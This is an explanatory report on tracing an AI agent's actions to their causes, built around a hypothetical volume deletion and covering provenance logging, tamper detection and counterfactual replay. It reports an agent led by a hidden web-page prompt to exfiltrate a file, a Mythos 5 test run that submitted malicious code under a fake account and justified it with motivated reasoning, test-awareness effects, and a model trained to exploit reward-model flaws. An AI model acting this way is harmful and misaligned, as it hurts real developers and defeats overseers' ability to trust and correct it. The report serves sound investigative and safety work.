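According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked the UK government's AI Security Institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

If the summary doesn't mention the ticket comment, the comment may have had no influence, it may have influenced the agent without the agent writing about it, or the agent may have written about it and the summary left it out. The published faithfulness rates for full traces don't measure how often this last omission happens. The encrypted block is worth keeping too, in case the provider agrees to decrypt it.

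### Reasoning before the deletion and explanations afterwards

The colleague who lost vol-A could also ask the agent for an explanation, but that explanation would be weaker evidence than a reason the agent wrote before it acted.

Young compared how often models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning and in the answer that followed. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of the cases where it influenced them, but in the answer in only about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The models had not been asked to explain themselves in the answer, so this comparison doesn't test explanations on request. But a harness that saves only the final message can lose most of the acknowledgements.

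If someone asks for an explanation the next morning, the model writes it from whatever the harness supplies, which may be a compacted history without the ticket or the original reasoning. The model can also now see that vol-A is gone and that someone is asking about it, which makes "it was idle" an obvious answer whatever caused the deletion. If the company switched to a newer model overnight, a different model will be explaining the choice.

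Reasoning written before the call avoids these particular problems. The model wrote it without knowing how the deletion would turn out, and the text was part of the input when the model produced the tool call, so it could have contributed to the choice. An explanation written the next morning can't have contributed, but it can still give the investigator a lead. If the agent names a ticket that nobody had thought to open, the investigator can look for it in the saved context.

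| Record | If it mentions the ticket comment | If it mentions only that vol-A was idle |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning from before the call | The agent considered the comment before deleting, though the deletion may not have depended on it | Some support for the cost explanation, but the comment or the error may still have influenced the call |
| Provider's summary of that reasoning | Probably the same, if the summary is accurate | Less support, because the summary may have left something out |
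| Encrypted reasoning | Nobody can tell without the provider | Nobody can tell without the provider |
| Final message at the end of the run | A lead to check against the context | Very little, because models often leave influences out of their answers |
| Explanation the next morning | A lead to check against the context | Almost nothing |

The reasons a trace mentions are generally more informative than the ones it leaves out. Anyone would expect an agent told to cut costs to write "Vol-A is idle." But "The cleanup failed on vol-A again, and deleting it should fix that" is harder to explain unless the error was at least part of what the agent was working on. Even without proof that the error caused the deletion, Dana would have good reason to check every other volume the agent deleted soon after a failed command.

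## Measurements of systems that link an agent's text to its effects

To check those volumes, Dana needs to know which command deleted each one, and the agent trace may not contain that. Suppose the trace's only entry is "`shell` runs `cleanup.sh`", and the script makes forty API calls. The harness started the script and saved what it printed, but did not record the calls, because the script is a separate program that nobody instrumented. CloudTrail recorded all forty under the session name `run-4471`, mixed with the calls from every other command in that run.

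### Below the tool call

An agent trace is an application-level record of what the harness or its instrumentation reported. A system-level record comes from the operating system of the machine where the harness runs, and lists the processes that started, the files they opened and the network connections they made. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, warn against substituting one for the other. A tool call in the trace doesn't prove that the command ran, and a record of a process connecting to a server doesn't show which tool call led to the connection.

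How much the system-level record adds for vol-A depends on how the agent wrote the script. If `cleanup.sh` runs the AWS command-line tool forty times, the operating system starts forty processes, each with a volume ID in its arguments. If it runs a Python program that loops over the volumes, there may be only one process, with some connections to EC2's address. The volume IDs are then inside encrypted requests, so a list of processes and connections won't show them.

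### AgentSight: matching replies to events

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) joins the two kinds of record without changing the agent or its harness. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Some of these programs attach to the encryption library and copy the text of model requests before encryption and of replies after decryption. Others follow every process the agent starts, directly or indirectly, and report the files, programs and connections involved, so they cover scripts that the harness doesn't instrument.

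An engine then links replies to events using three signals:

- the process descends from the agent's own process
- the event follows a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- text from the reply, such as a filename or command, reappears in the arguments of a system call

For vol-A, the model's reply at 14:32:06 names `cleanup.sh`. A moment later, the harness starts a child process with that name in its arguments, and the processes that call AWS descend from that child. A second language model reads the linked events and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

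Zheng and colleagues tried this on three cases. In the first, a coding agent building a project followed the project's instructions to a web page with a hidden prompt, then sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence from the page to the transfer and reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In the second case, a research agent kept repeating a failed web search with the same wrong arguments. In the third, six coding agents worked on one project, and the 3,153 events showed that they blocked each other by locking the same files.

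The paper calls these links definitive, which is too strong. Nearness in time and matching text are good clues, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the engine links an event to the wrong reply. The two runs of `cleanup.sh` from the storage and deployment tasks would be hard to link correctly if one harness process handled both tasks, because the scripts would have the same ancestor, the same name and nearly the same start time.

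Wong and Chen's ExecWeave links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits the command within a time window, three seconds by default. In tests with constructed events, it made no link when several processes fitted, whereas a rule that always chose the nearest process produced false links. ExecWeave still made a false link when the true process was missing from the record and one similar process remained.

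The portable version of ExecWeave can miss processes because it checks for new ones at intervals. It detected processes lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it checked every 500. A short command to delete a volume could easily start and finish between two checks. Wong and Chen also have a Linux version that follows system calls directly.

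### AgentLoupe: labels that stay on files

If the agent wrote `cleanup.sh` at 11:00 and scheduled it for 14:32, the operating system's scheduler would start the script hours after the model's reply. The script wouldn't descend from the agent's process either, so AgentSight couldn't use process ancestry or timing to link the script to the reply.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address this by attaching the link to the file. When the agent sends a new prompt, AgentLoupe gives a number, or label, to the part of the program that sent it. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

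1. A new process inherits the label of the process that started it.
2. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label.
3. When another process opens or runs that file, it takes the label from the file.
4. Network connections pass labels between processes in a similar way.

At 14:32 the scheduler opens the script and picks up the label from 11:00. The connection to EC2 gets the same label, so no one has to guess the link from the time or the wording. Each independent prompt starts a new label, because otherwise everything the agent touched would soon share one. If the agent had already read a file with an older label, AgentLoupe stores a pointer from the new label to the old one.

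Bao and colleagues tested two cases. In one, an agent installed an hourly job that later opened a network connection (in the test, back to the same machine), and the labels linked the connection to the conversation in which the agent wrote the script. That conversation included five exchanges with the model under one label, so an investigator would probably also need the time of the file write to identify the right exchange. In the other case, one session wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A later session ran the command in that instruction, and the label on the file connected the two sessions.

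They argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both connections, but they didn't run it on these cases and leave a direct comparison to future work. They also say they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread, and both errors would matter in an investigation. For example, a nightly backup program that reads every file on the machine could pick up the label from `cleanup.sh`, and its own calls to AWS would then appear to come from Dana's task. The label shows only that the agent's output could have reached a process, not that it affected what the process did.

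### Agent-Warden: files and processes without prompts

AgentSight and AgentLoupe both copy decrypted prompts, which a company might not want if its support tickets contain customer data. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks only processes and files. It marks each one only as connected to the agent or not, so the record can show that the agent's work led to a file or process but not which prompt started it.

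The marker passes from a parent process to its child, from a process to a file it writes, and from a file to a process that reads it. When a child process ends, its parent also receives the marker. This last rule will sometimes mark a parent that never used the child's output, but Cui and colleagues accept this because they could otherwise lose track of short-lived helper processes.

In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a file, another command renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring program read it later. Langfuse, a commercial tool for agent traces, recorded only what happened inside the instrumented agent. Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of its two designs and two kinds of processor. Because every run repeated the same scenario, the results are good evidence of reliability but little evidence of accuracy on other workloads.

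| System | Basis for a link | Added running time | Accuracy of the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Ancestry, timing and matching text | 0.4–4.9% | Not reported |
| AgentLoupe | Labels on processes, files and connections | 4.5–8.0% | Not measured |
| Agent-Warden | One marker on processes and files | 0.2–3.5% | Expected chain in all 120 runs of one scenario |
| ExecWeave, portable version | The only observed process that fits | 62–409% | Not measured overall; wrong in tests where the true process was missing |

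The running times come from different workloads, and ExecWeave's workload created many files and processes, which is demanding for a monitor. But Bao and colleagues also ran AgentSight on their own three tasks, where it added 1.7% to 4.5% to the running time. AgentLoupe with its labels switched off added at most 3.1%, so spreading the labels accounts for most of its extra running time.

### Where the machine's record stops

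All four systems observe the machine where the harness runs. AWS deletes the volume on its own computers, and AgentLoupe's label isn't sent with the request. If the agent instead asks a vendor's remote MCP server to tidy up the storage and that server makes the forty calls, the local record contains only one connection to the vendor. Wong and Chen acknowledge the same limit for hosted models and remote tools unless the provider supplies its own records. Agent-Warden doesn't record even that connection, because it doesn't yet cover the network. It also misses file access through memory instead of ordinary reads and writes, and its markers can disappear when the machine restarts.

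From that point on, the record has to come from CloudTrail, and its entries must contain something that can be matched to the harness's records. The credentials are a good place to put it because they reach AWS. *OpenKedge* (2026) describes a system in which the agent first submits an intent for approval. If the intent is approved, the agent gets a temporary identity that can access only the target resource. An agent approved to delete vol-A could not delete vol-B, and CloudTrail's entry would show an identity created for that one request. The system also keeps a linked record of the intent, its context, the policy checks and the outcome.

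*OpenKedge* presents the resulting changes as fully explainable. They would be much easier to trace than forty calls made under a shared role, but the recorded intent is only the agent's stated rationale.

### The graph for vol-A

Once the records are joined, an investigator can arrange them as a provenance graph, which shows where each piece of information came from and what it led to. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on the subject and defines two kinds of node. Evidence units are pieces of content, such as a prompt, a retrieved document, a tool argument or a result. Execution units are events, such as a model call or a tool run. Nine types of relation connect the nodes. The table shows part of the graph for vol-A, in a run where the agent deleted the volume with a direct command.

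| From | Relation | To | How anyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call at 14:32:04 | used | Dana's request | Harness log |
| Model call at 14:32:04 | used | List of volumes, with vol-A unattached | Harness log |
| Model call at 14:32:04 | used | Ticket comment | Harness log |
| Model call at 14:32:04 | used | Error message naming vol-A | Harness log |
| Model call at 14:32:04 | generated | Command to delete vol-A | Harness log |
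| Shell run at 14:32:06 | used | Command to delete vol-A | Harness log |
| Shell run at 14:32:06 | triggered | `DeleteVolume` in CloudTrail | Matching request ID |
| List of volumes | supports | "vol-A is idle" | Someone compares the two |
| Command to delete vol-A | depends on | The list, the comment or the error | Only an experiment can show which |

The "used" relation means only that the text was in the model's input. "Depends on" means that the command would have been different without the text, and the three explanations of the deletion differ in that last row. "Supports" means that the text justifies the command, whether or not the command depends on it. The list of volumes may fully justify deleting vol-A even if the agent acted because of the error, and a false note in the agent's memory can cause a deletion that nothing justifies.

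Wang and colleagues also record whether the software logged each relation, a person or model inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it. If the agent writes that it deleted vol-A because the volume was idle, the graph can include that link, marked as declared. Two events are not linked just because one came right after the other.

Recording every token instead of every step costs more and still can't produce a "depends on" relation, because no log contains one. Wang and colleagues would keep logging each step and spend the money on the ability to rerun the agent with an input removed.

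A graph can also look more certain than it is. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds one for sessions with the Codex agent, so that a reviewer can trace the agent's final claim back to the files and tests behind it. Ordinary software extracts the individual records, but a language model groups them and infers which ones support which claims. The interface therefore lets the reviewer open the original record behind any part of the graph. In the vol-A case, someone who saw an arrow from "vol-A is idle" to the deletion should check whether it came from a log or from a model's inference.

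### What compaction and memory leave out

The graph also depends on the harness keeping the text that each node stands for. Suppose Dana's request at 13:58 included "leave anything the audit team is using", but the harness's summary at 14:20 was only "cut storage costs in the test account". The condition was then no longer in the agent's context, but someone who read Dana's message and the deletion would conclude that the agent had ignored her. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which compaction methods kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set.

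Memory can also obscure where a claim came from. If an agent reads in a ticket that unattached disks are safe to delete and saves this as a note, the claim will look like general knowledge when the agent retrieves it. If the harness later merges several notes into one, the merged note can keep the claim but lose the record of who made it.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record each time it moves or rewrites text. The right-hand column fills in their main fields for vol-A, with invented IDs.

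| Event | Fields to record | Entry for vol-A |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a tool result | Source, trust label, hash of the text | `s-5`: ticket comment, untrusted |
| Harness compacts the history | Names and constraints kept or dropped; hash and location of the full transcript | Dropped: "leave anything the audit team is using" |
| Agent saves a memory | IDs and labels of the source text, who wrote the memory, result of any check | `m-17`: from `s-5`, unchecked |
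| Harness merges memories | Source entries, how much authority the source had, entries replaced | `m-30`: from `m-17`, authority of a ticket comment |
| Harness builds a prompt | Hashes of instruction files, tool descriptions and recalled memories | Prompt at 14:32 includes `m-30` |
| Agent acts | Tool, arguments, inputs, approval and how often the agent has used it, time | Delete vol-A; inputs include `m-30` |

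An investigator could follow the IDs back from the deletion to `m-30`, then `m-17`, then the ticket. The records are small, averaging 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's test software, because they point to the text instead of copying it. The company has to store the text elsewhere and keep any conversation that contributed to a memory for as long as it keeps the memory. Wang and colleagues also propose marking each memory as a direct observation, a fact extracted from a document or the agent's own inference, so that "unattached disks are safe to delete" would not be mistaken for something the agent had verified.

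These fields show which text went into a summary, but not which sentence in that text shaped it. If the harness compacts thirty steps into one paragraph, the fields list all thirty as sources. Summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, as Shah and Kathrotia suggest, would at least keep Dana's instructions apart from the ticket.

Text can affect the model after it has been removed from the prompt. To save time, a server may keep the model's intermediate calculations from earlier in a session, and these can remain after the harness abandons a step and removes its text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which such leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. They expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's state between calls. They propose recording the server's session and cache IDs with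 each rollback, or noting that the provider doesn't reveal them. Without such records, a saved prompt that lacks the ticket comment doesn't quite prove that the comment had no influence.

### A log that the harness does not write

The harness writes all of the records in that table, and Shah and Kathrotia assume that nobody has compromised it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) dropped that assumption. In 28 runs, a harness left something out of its own hash-chained record or added something false. The hash chain flagged none of these runs, as Zhao's proof about completeness would predict for the omissions. A log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

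The outside log covers the messages between the harness and the model, and the processes and files on the machine. AgentSight monitors much the same places, but Dai and colleagues compare the outside log with the harness's record to find entries that appear in only one of them. In a later test with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. In an earlier set, twenty people reading carefully, with three assigned to each record and the majority deciding, noticed only 37% of the alterations.

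Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those containing several tool calls at once. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent saved neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, and the saved records looked complete. The harness might not have saved a rejected attempt to delete vol-A, which an investigator would want to see.

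None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework's own software. A log kept outside the framework can miss activity that never crosses the points it monitors, and whoever runs the log could rewrite it. To test for that, Dai and colleagues compared their log with the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched.

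Dana's company can get part of this protection from CloudTrail and Bedrock's log of model calls, because AWS writes both. This works less well in a dispute with AWS itself, such as one over something AWS's own agent did. CloudTrail provides hashes for checking that its log files haven't been changed, but Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) point out in *Agent Flight Recorder* that this check relies on trusting AWS. The company could guard against later edits by keeping its own copies of the hashes.

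## Experiments on finding the cause of an action

Even if Dana's company has kept every record of the vol-A run and can trust all of them, someone still has to read the trace and work out what went wrong. A run can contain hundreds of steps, and an early mistake may have no visible effect until much later.

### Finding the faulty step

Researchers call this work failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of it called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The correct answer for each run is the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the runs, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. To call an error decisive, they had to judge how the run would have gone without it, which the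 log doesn't show.

Language models found few of these errors. A model that read the whole log at once named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases. The best of the first three methods for finding the exact step was to show the model one step at a time and stop at the first apparent mistake. This was right 14.2% of the time, compared with an expected average of about 11.6% for random guessing. A model acting as a judge can also blame the right agent for the wrong reason. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a judge using GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of one system's failures but the right step in only 6.9%.

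*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the broader task of finding and classifying every error in 148 traces recorded with OpenTelemetry. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 11% of errors. Some traces were too long for several of the models to read. Human annotators took 30 to 40 minutes per trace.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a model map which steps used information from which earlier steps, then follow suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) splits a trace into spans and judges each separately, so longer traces are no harder to read. Very long runs remain difficult, as *LongRCA Bench* (2026) shows using 1,140 of them.

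| Test | What the model must find | Earlier best | Best in these 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Exact step | 14.2% | 52.7% |
| TRAIL, research questions | Location and type of errors | 18.3% | 61.6% |
| TRAIL, coding tasks | Location and type of errors | 5.0% | 63.8% |
| LongRCA Bench | Exact step | 13.2% | 24.1% |

Better models account for part of the gain on Who&When. The best of the three original methods reached 31.5% with the same model that DeFA used to reach 52.7%.

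Diagnosis also depends on what the trace contains. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a diagnosing agent given the full traces of 220 failures found the step that caused the failure in 30.3% of them. Without each step's input and the description of the system, it found the step in only about 17%. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out these inputs, so a company that accepts the defaults makes failures considerably harder to investigate.

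High scores are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, the labels are less certain for longer runs. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement between human labellers was 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for longer coding tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Second, a method can sometimes match the labels without any understanding of the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. Most of the failures they tested were runs in which the agent gave up, and by convention the label goes on the point where it did so. When they checked 596 failures by replay, only 66 had a step that made success impossible. On those 66, naming the last step did little better than chance.

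### Why a step is easier to find than an objective

An investigator can easily find the step that deleted vol-A, because the command is in the trace at 14:32:06 and the request ID connects it to CloudTrail. Finding that step would count as a success on a failure attribution benchmark, but the colleague would still not know why the agent issued the command.

Steps are easier to identify than objectives because they come in a numbered list, and an investigator can test each one by changing it and seeing whether the outcome changes. Objectives are not listed this way, and several can lead to the same step. On 300 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of cases but named the type of error correctly in only 41.0%. Even the error type, such as a wrong tool parameter, describes the mistake, not the agent's goal.

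Who&When Pro is also unusually favourable to the investigator. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro inserted a known error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew the cause of each failure.

Fixing a failed run doesn't establish what caused the failure. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ask a model to pick one step in a failed run and propose a different action. They restore the simulated environment to that step, make the change, and let the original agent continue five times. They also replay the agent's own action five times, because the agent might succeed on a second attempt anyway. If four runs succeed with the new action and one with the original, the diagnosis scores 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points.

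Grok 4.7 did best of 13 models, gaining 51.3 points on 62 failures, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Canale and Soulis point out that an effective fix need not be made at the earliest cause. In the vol-A run, a backup at 14:31 would have saved the data whether the agent was cutting costs, following the ticket or clearing an error.

### Replay as a causal test

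Replay can test causes as well as fixes. The investigator runs the model again from the recorded context, then repeats this with one element changed. If the agent deletes vol-A less often without the ticket comment, the comment made the deletion more likely. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should have this kind of evidence. They describe four kinds of change, which the table applies to the vol-A deletion.

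| Change to the recorded history | Version for vol-A | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an error | Replace the failed cleanup with a successful one | Whether the agent was reacting to the failure |
| Keep the words but change their source | Put the ticket comment in Dana's message | Whether it matters who seems to be speaking |
| Substitute neutral text of the same length | Replace the comment with one about a printer | Whether the content mattered, or only the extra text |
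| Add something new | Insert an error that names vol-B | Whether the agent deletes whatever an error names |

Changing the apparent source of a claim can have a large effect on whether a model corrects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected the same false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it seemed to come from the model's own thoughts.

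A replay of vol-A needs these records:

- **The exact context.** This includes the system instructions, every message in order, retrieved memories and any compacted history. A summary of the context is a different input.
- **The model version.** A name such as "latest" can refer to a different model a month later, and the provider may have withdrawn the original.
- **The tool definitions.** The model chose from the tools and descriptions available at 14:32, and a later version of the harness may describe them differently.
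- **The tool results.** vol-A no longer exists, so a fresh listing of volumes would not match what the agent saw.
- **The sampling settings.** These control how the model picks among possible outputs, and include the temperature, any random seed and the reasoning level.

These are enough to repeat the one model call that produced the deletion command, because the model sees only text. To let the agent continue for several more steps, the investigator also needs an environment where the agent can run commands. This could be a copy of the test account or software that imitates AWS, and its state has to match the original.

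If the ticket comment remains only in the encrypted item that Codex created at 14:20, the company can't remove the comment. It would have to start the replay from an earlier prompt.

Starting earlier may be better anyway. Suppose the agent read the comment at 14:05 and wrote "vol-A is left over from the migration" at 14:10. If the investigator deleted only the comment from the 14:32 context, the agent's conclusion would remain, and the comment would seem to have little effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish the direct effect of what the agent is shown, with the state of the world held fixed, from the total effect of an event. To measure the comment's total effect, the investigator would have to start just before 14:05 and rerun the next 27 minutes without it.

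### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

One replay of each kind isn't enough, because a model can respond differently to the same input. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one. At a temperature above zero, the pick is partly random. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so it should make the picks repeatable.

Small rounding differences can change the result even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on its hardware and on how many requests it is handling together. If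 two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after it may differ.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a small test of whether a model repeats its reply when it gets an identical request with the same seed. On another company's server, at temperature 1.0, none of four comparable pairs of replies matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs is very few, and the other company's system may have ignored the seed. But customers of hosted models have the same problem, because they can't check what the server does with a seed.

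The agent's environment can also change between runs. In a test without a language model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and ran the same fixed instructions. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the snapshots hadn't saved the position in the sequence of random numbers. All 24 matched the original run once the snapshots included it.

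An investigator who only compared replays with each other would have missed this problem. It is safer to replay the run unchanged first and compare the result with the original record.

Experimenters also have to decide in advance what counts as a match. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. One version used the declared settings, and the other also reset the random number generator before every step.

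| What had to match the original | Matches with declared settings | Matches with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most mismatches under the strictest standard were in printed text about when login tokens expired. These did not affect code that was fixed in advance. But a live agent reads such text before choosing its next action, so even a trivial difference could lead it to act differently.

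### Fifty replays of the deletion

In a hypothetical example, Dana's company replays the 14:32 call 50 times with the full context, and the agent deletes vol-A in 31 of the replays. The company then removes the ticket comment and everything the agent wrote based on it. In another 50 replays, the agent deletes vol-A twice.

The difference is 31/50 − 2/50 = 62% − 4% = 58 percentage points. Another 100 replays would give a slightly different figure, so the company also needs a 95% interval. The usual approximation starts with the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance:

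√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 50) ≈ 0.074

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14.5 points, either way, so it runs from about 43 to 73 points. A gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. In this setup, the comment makes the agent much more likely to delete vol-A.

At least 29 of the 31 deletions (94%) depended on the comment, by the same subtraction as in the monitoring score. If the original run was like the replays, its deletion probably depended on it too, though replays cannot rule out that it was an exception. The estimate also fails if the model version has changed or the saved context is incomplete.

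The 19 replays in which the agent didn't delete vol-A show that the deletion at 14:32 wasn't inevitable. They aren't evidence against the comment as a cause, but they do mean that even a perfect account of the context might explain only why the deletion was likely.

The experiment also does not establish the agent's objective, because the comment may have worked just by repeating the volume's name. The company could test this with a comment that mentions vol-A without suggesting its deletion, such as "vol-A was resized last year". If the agent still deleted the volume in 28 of 50 replays, the mention alone would explain most of the effect.

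When different parts of the context are removed in turn, the resulting drops in the deletion rate can add up to more than the original rate. Suppose the company restores the comment, removes the error message instead, and sees 5 deletions in 50, a drop of 52 percentage points. The two drops total 110 points, although the original rate was only 62%. This can happen when the deletion usually needs both the comment and the error. Both would then be causes of the deletion, and it would make little sense to ask what share was due to each.

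The company should choose which parts to test before it starts. If it removed 20 irrelevant sentences one at a time and used a 95% interval for each, it could expect about one to look important by chance.

### Replaying a real attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used replay to investigate an attack on real people. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models' hacking abilities with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to selected organisations, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

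The task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used a fake account to vouch for it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI had the agent's reasoning, which included the thought that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real". Even so, the agent apparently concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. Like AISI, Dana's company could use a complete trace to read what the agent wrote and did, but not to determine what it had believed.

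AISI (2026) published its follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes experiments in simulated copies of the original test. The researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

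| What the investigators changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| They edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test | The attack rate did not fall |
| They asked about harm instead of letting the model continue | Mythos 5 often said that the attack would harm real people, in situations where it frequently attacked |
| Anthropic replayed one point in the transcript with different models | Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models in 0% to 13% |

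The Anthropic figures come from Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. They are strong evidence that the choice of model mattered, since the models continued from the same transcript. Most of Mythos 5's 43 original runs contained no unsanctioned action, so the 83% figure is not its attack rate across all tests. A replay from a late point doesn't measure how likely the agent was to reach that point.

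AISI's edit to the summary tests the agent's stated rationale. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed that the people were simulated, clear information that they were real should have reduced the attacks. It didn't, which suggests that the model was going to attack anyway and used the belief as a justification. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and The Indian Express reports that the model never made the opposite error of wrongly arguing that its targets were real. Alternatively, the model may have seen the edit and not believed it. Its answers to the direct question make this less likely, but the model may treat a question differently from a task in progress.

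Replay also complicates the analysis because the targets in AISI's copies were simulated, while those in July were real. The agent in July was therefore wrong to call its targets simulated, but a model that said this in a replay was right, even if its argument was poor. An agent that notices it is in a test may attack more freely because it expects to do no harm, or behave better because it expects someone to be watching. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same invalid justifications in the replays as in the original incident. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

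Good behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model notices it is being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

Dana's company would face a milder version of this problem. An imitation AWS account with only four volumes and round-number creation dates might look fake, and the agent might then delete vol-A more readily than it would in a real account. If that raised the deletion rate equally with and without the comment, the 58-point difference would not change. But the difference would be misleading if the agent took the comment itself as a sign of a test. Repeating only the one call from the saved context avoids most of this problem, because everything the model reads then comes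 from the real account.

### Looking for the objective inside the model

In all of these experiments, an investigator changes the model's input and observes its output. An investigator with access to the model itself can also look for an objective in its training data and internal activity.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, so the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

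| Access | Teams | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (the numbers that define it) and its training data | 3 | All 3 |
| Conversations with the model through an API | 1 | No |

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to get the model to give revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. The training data was an especially good source of clues because it included documents describing the flaws. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed.

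A company that rents a hosted model has roughly the same access as the team that failed. A company that runs an open-weight model has the weights, but usually not the training data. Either company's task is also harder than the teams' because the goal it is looking for may have been brief. The chocolate habit came from a lasting objective that appeared in many conversations, so the teams could keep probing for it. If the agent in the vol-A run switched from saving money to clearing an error for a few calls, the model's training might contain no trace of that goal.

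Internal activity during the run could in principle reveal such a temporary goal. Anthropic found unwritten thoughts about a grader in Mythos Preview, which is the kind of evidence an investigator would want. Simpler measurements provide much less. For example, Naagarajan and Streif recorded an agent's activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) just before each action. They averaged these over successful runs and scored each of the other runs by how far its most unusual step was from that average.

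In a test on 660 runs of customer-service tasks, the activation score was higher for a randomly chosen failed run than for a randomly chosen successful one 78.7% of the time. Chance would give 50%. A score based on the transcript's length reached 64.0%, and one based on its text reached 55.1%. For failures without a tool error, the activation score's figure fell to 62.4%.
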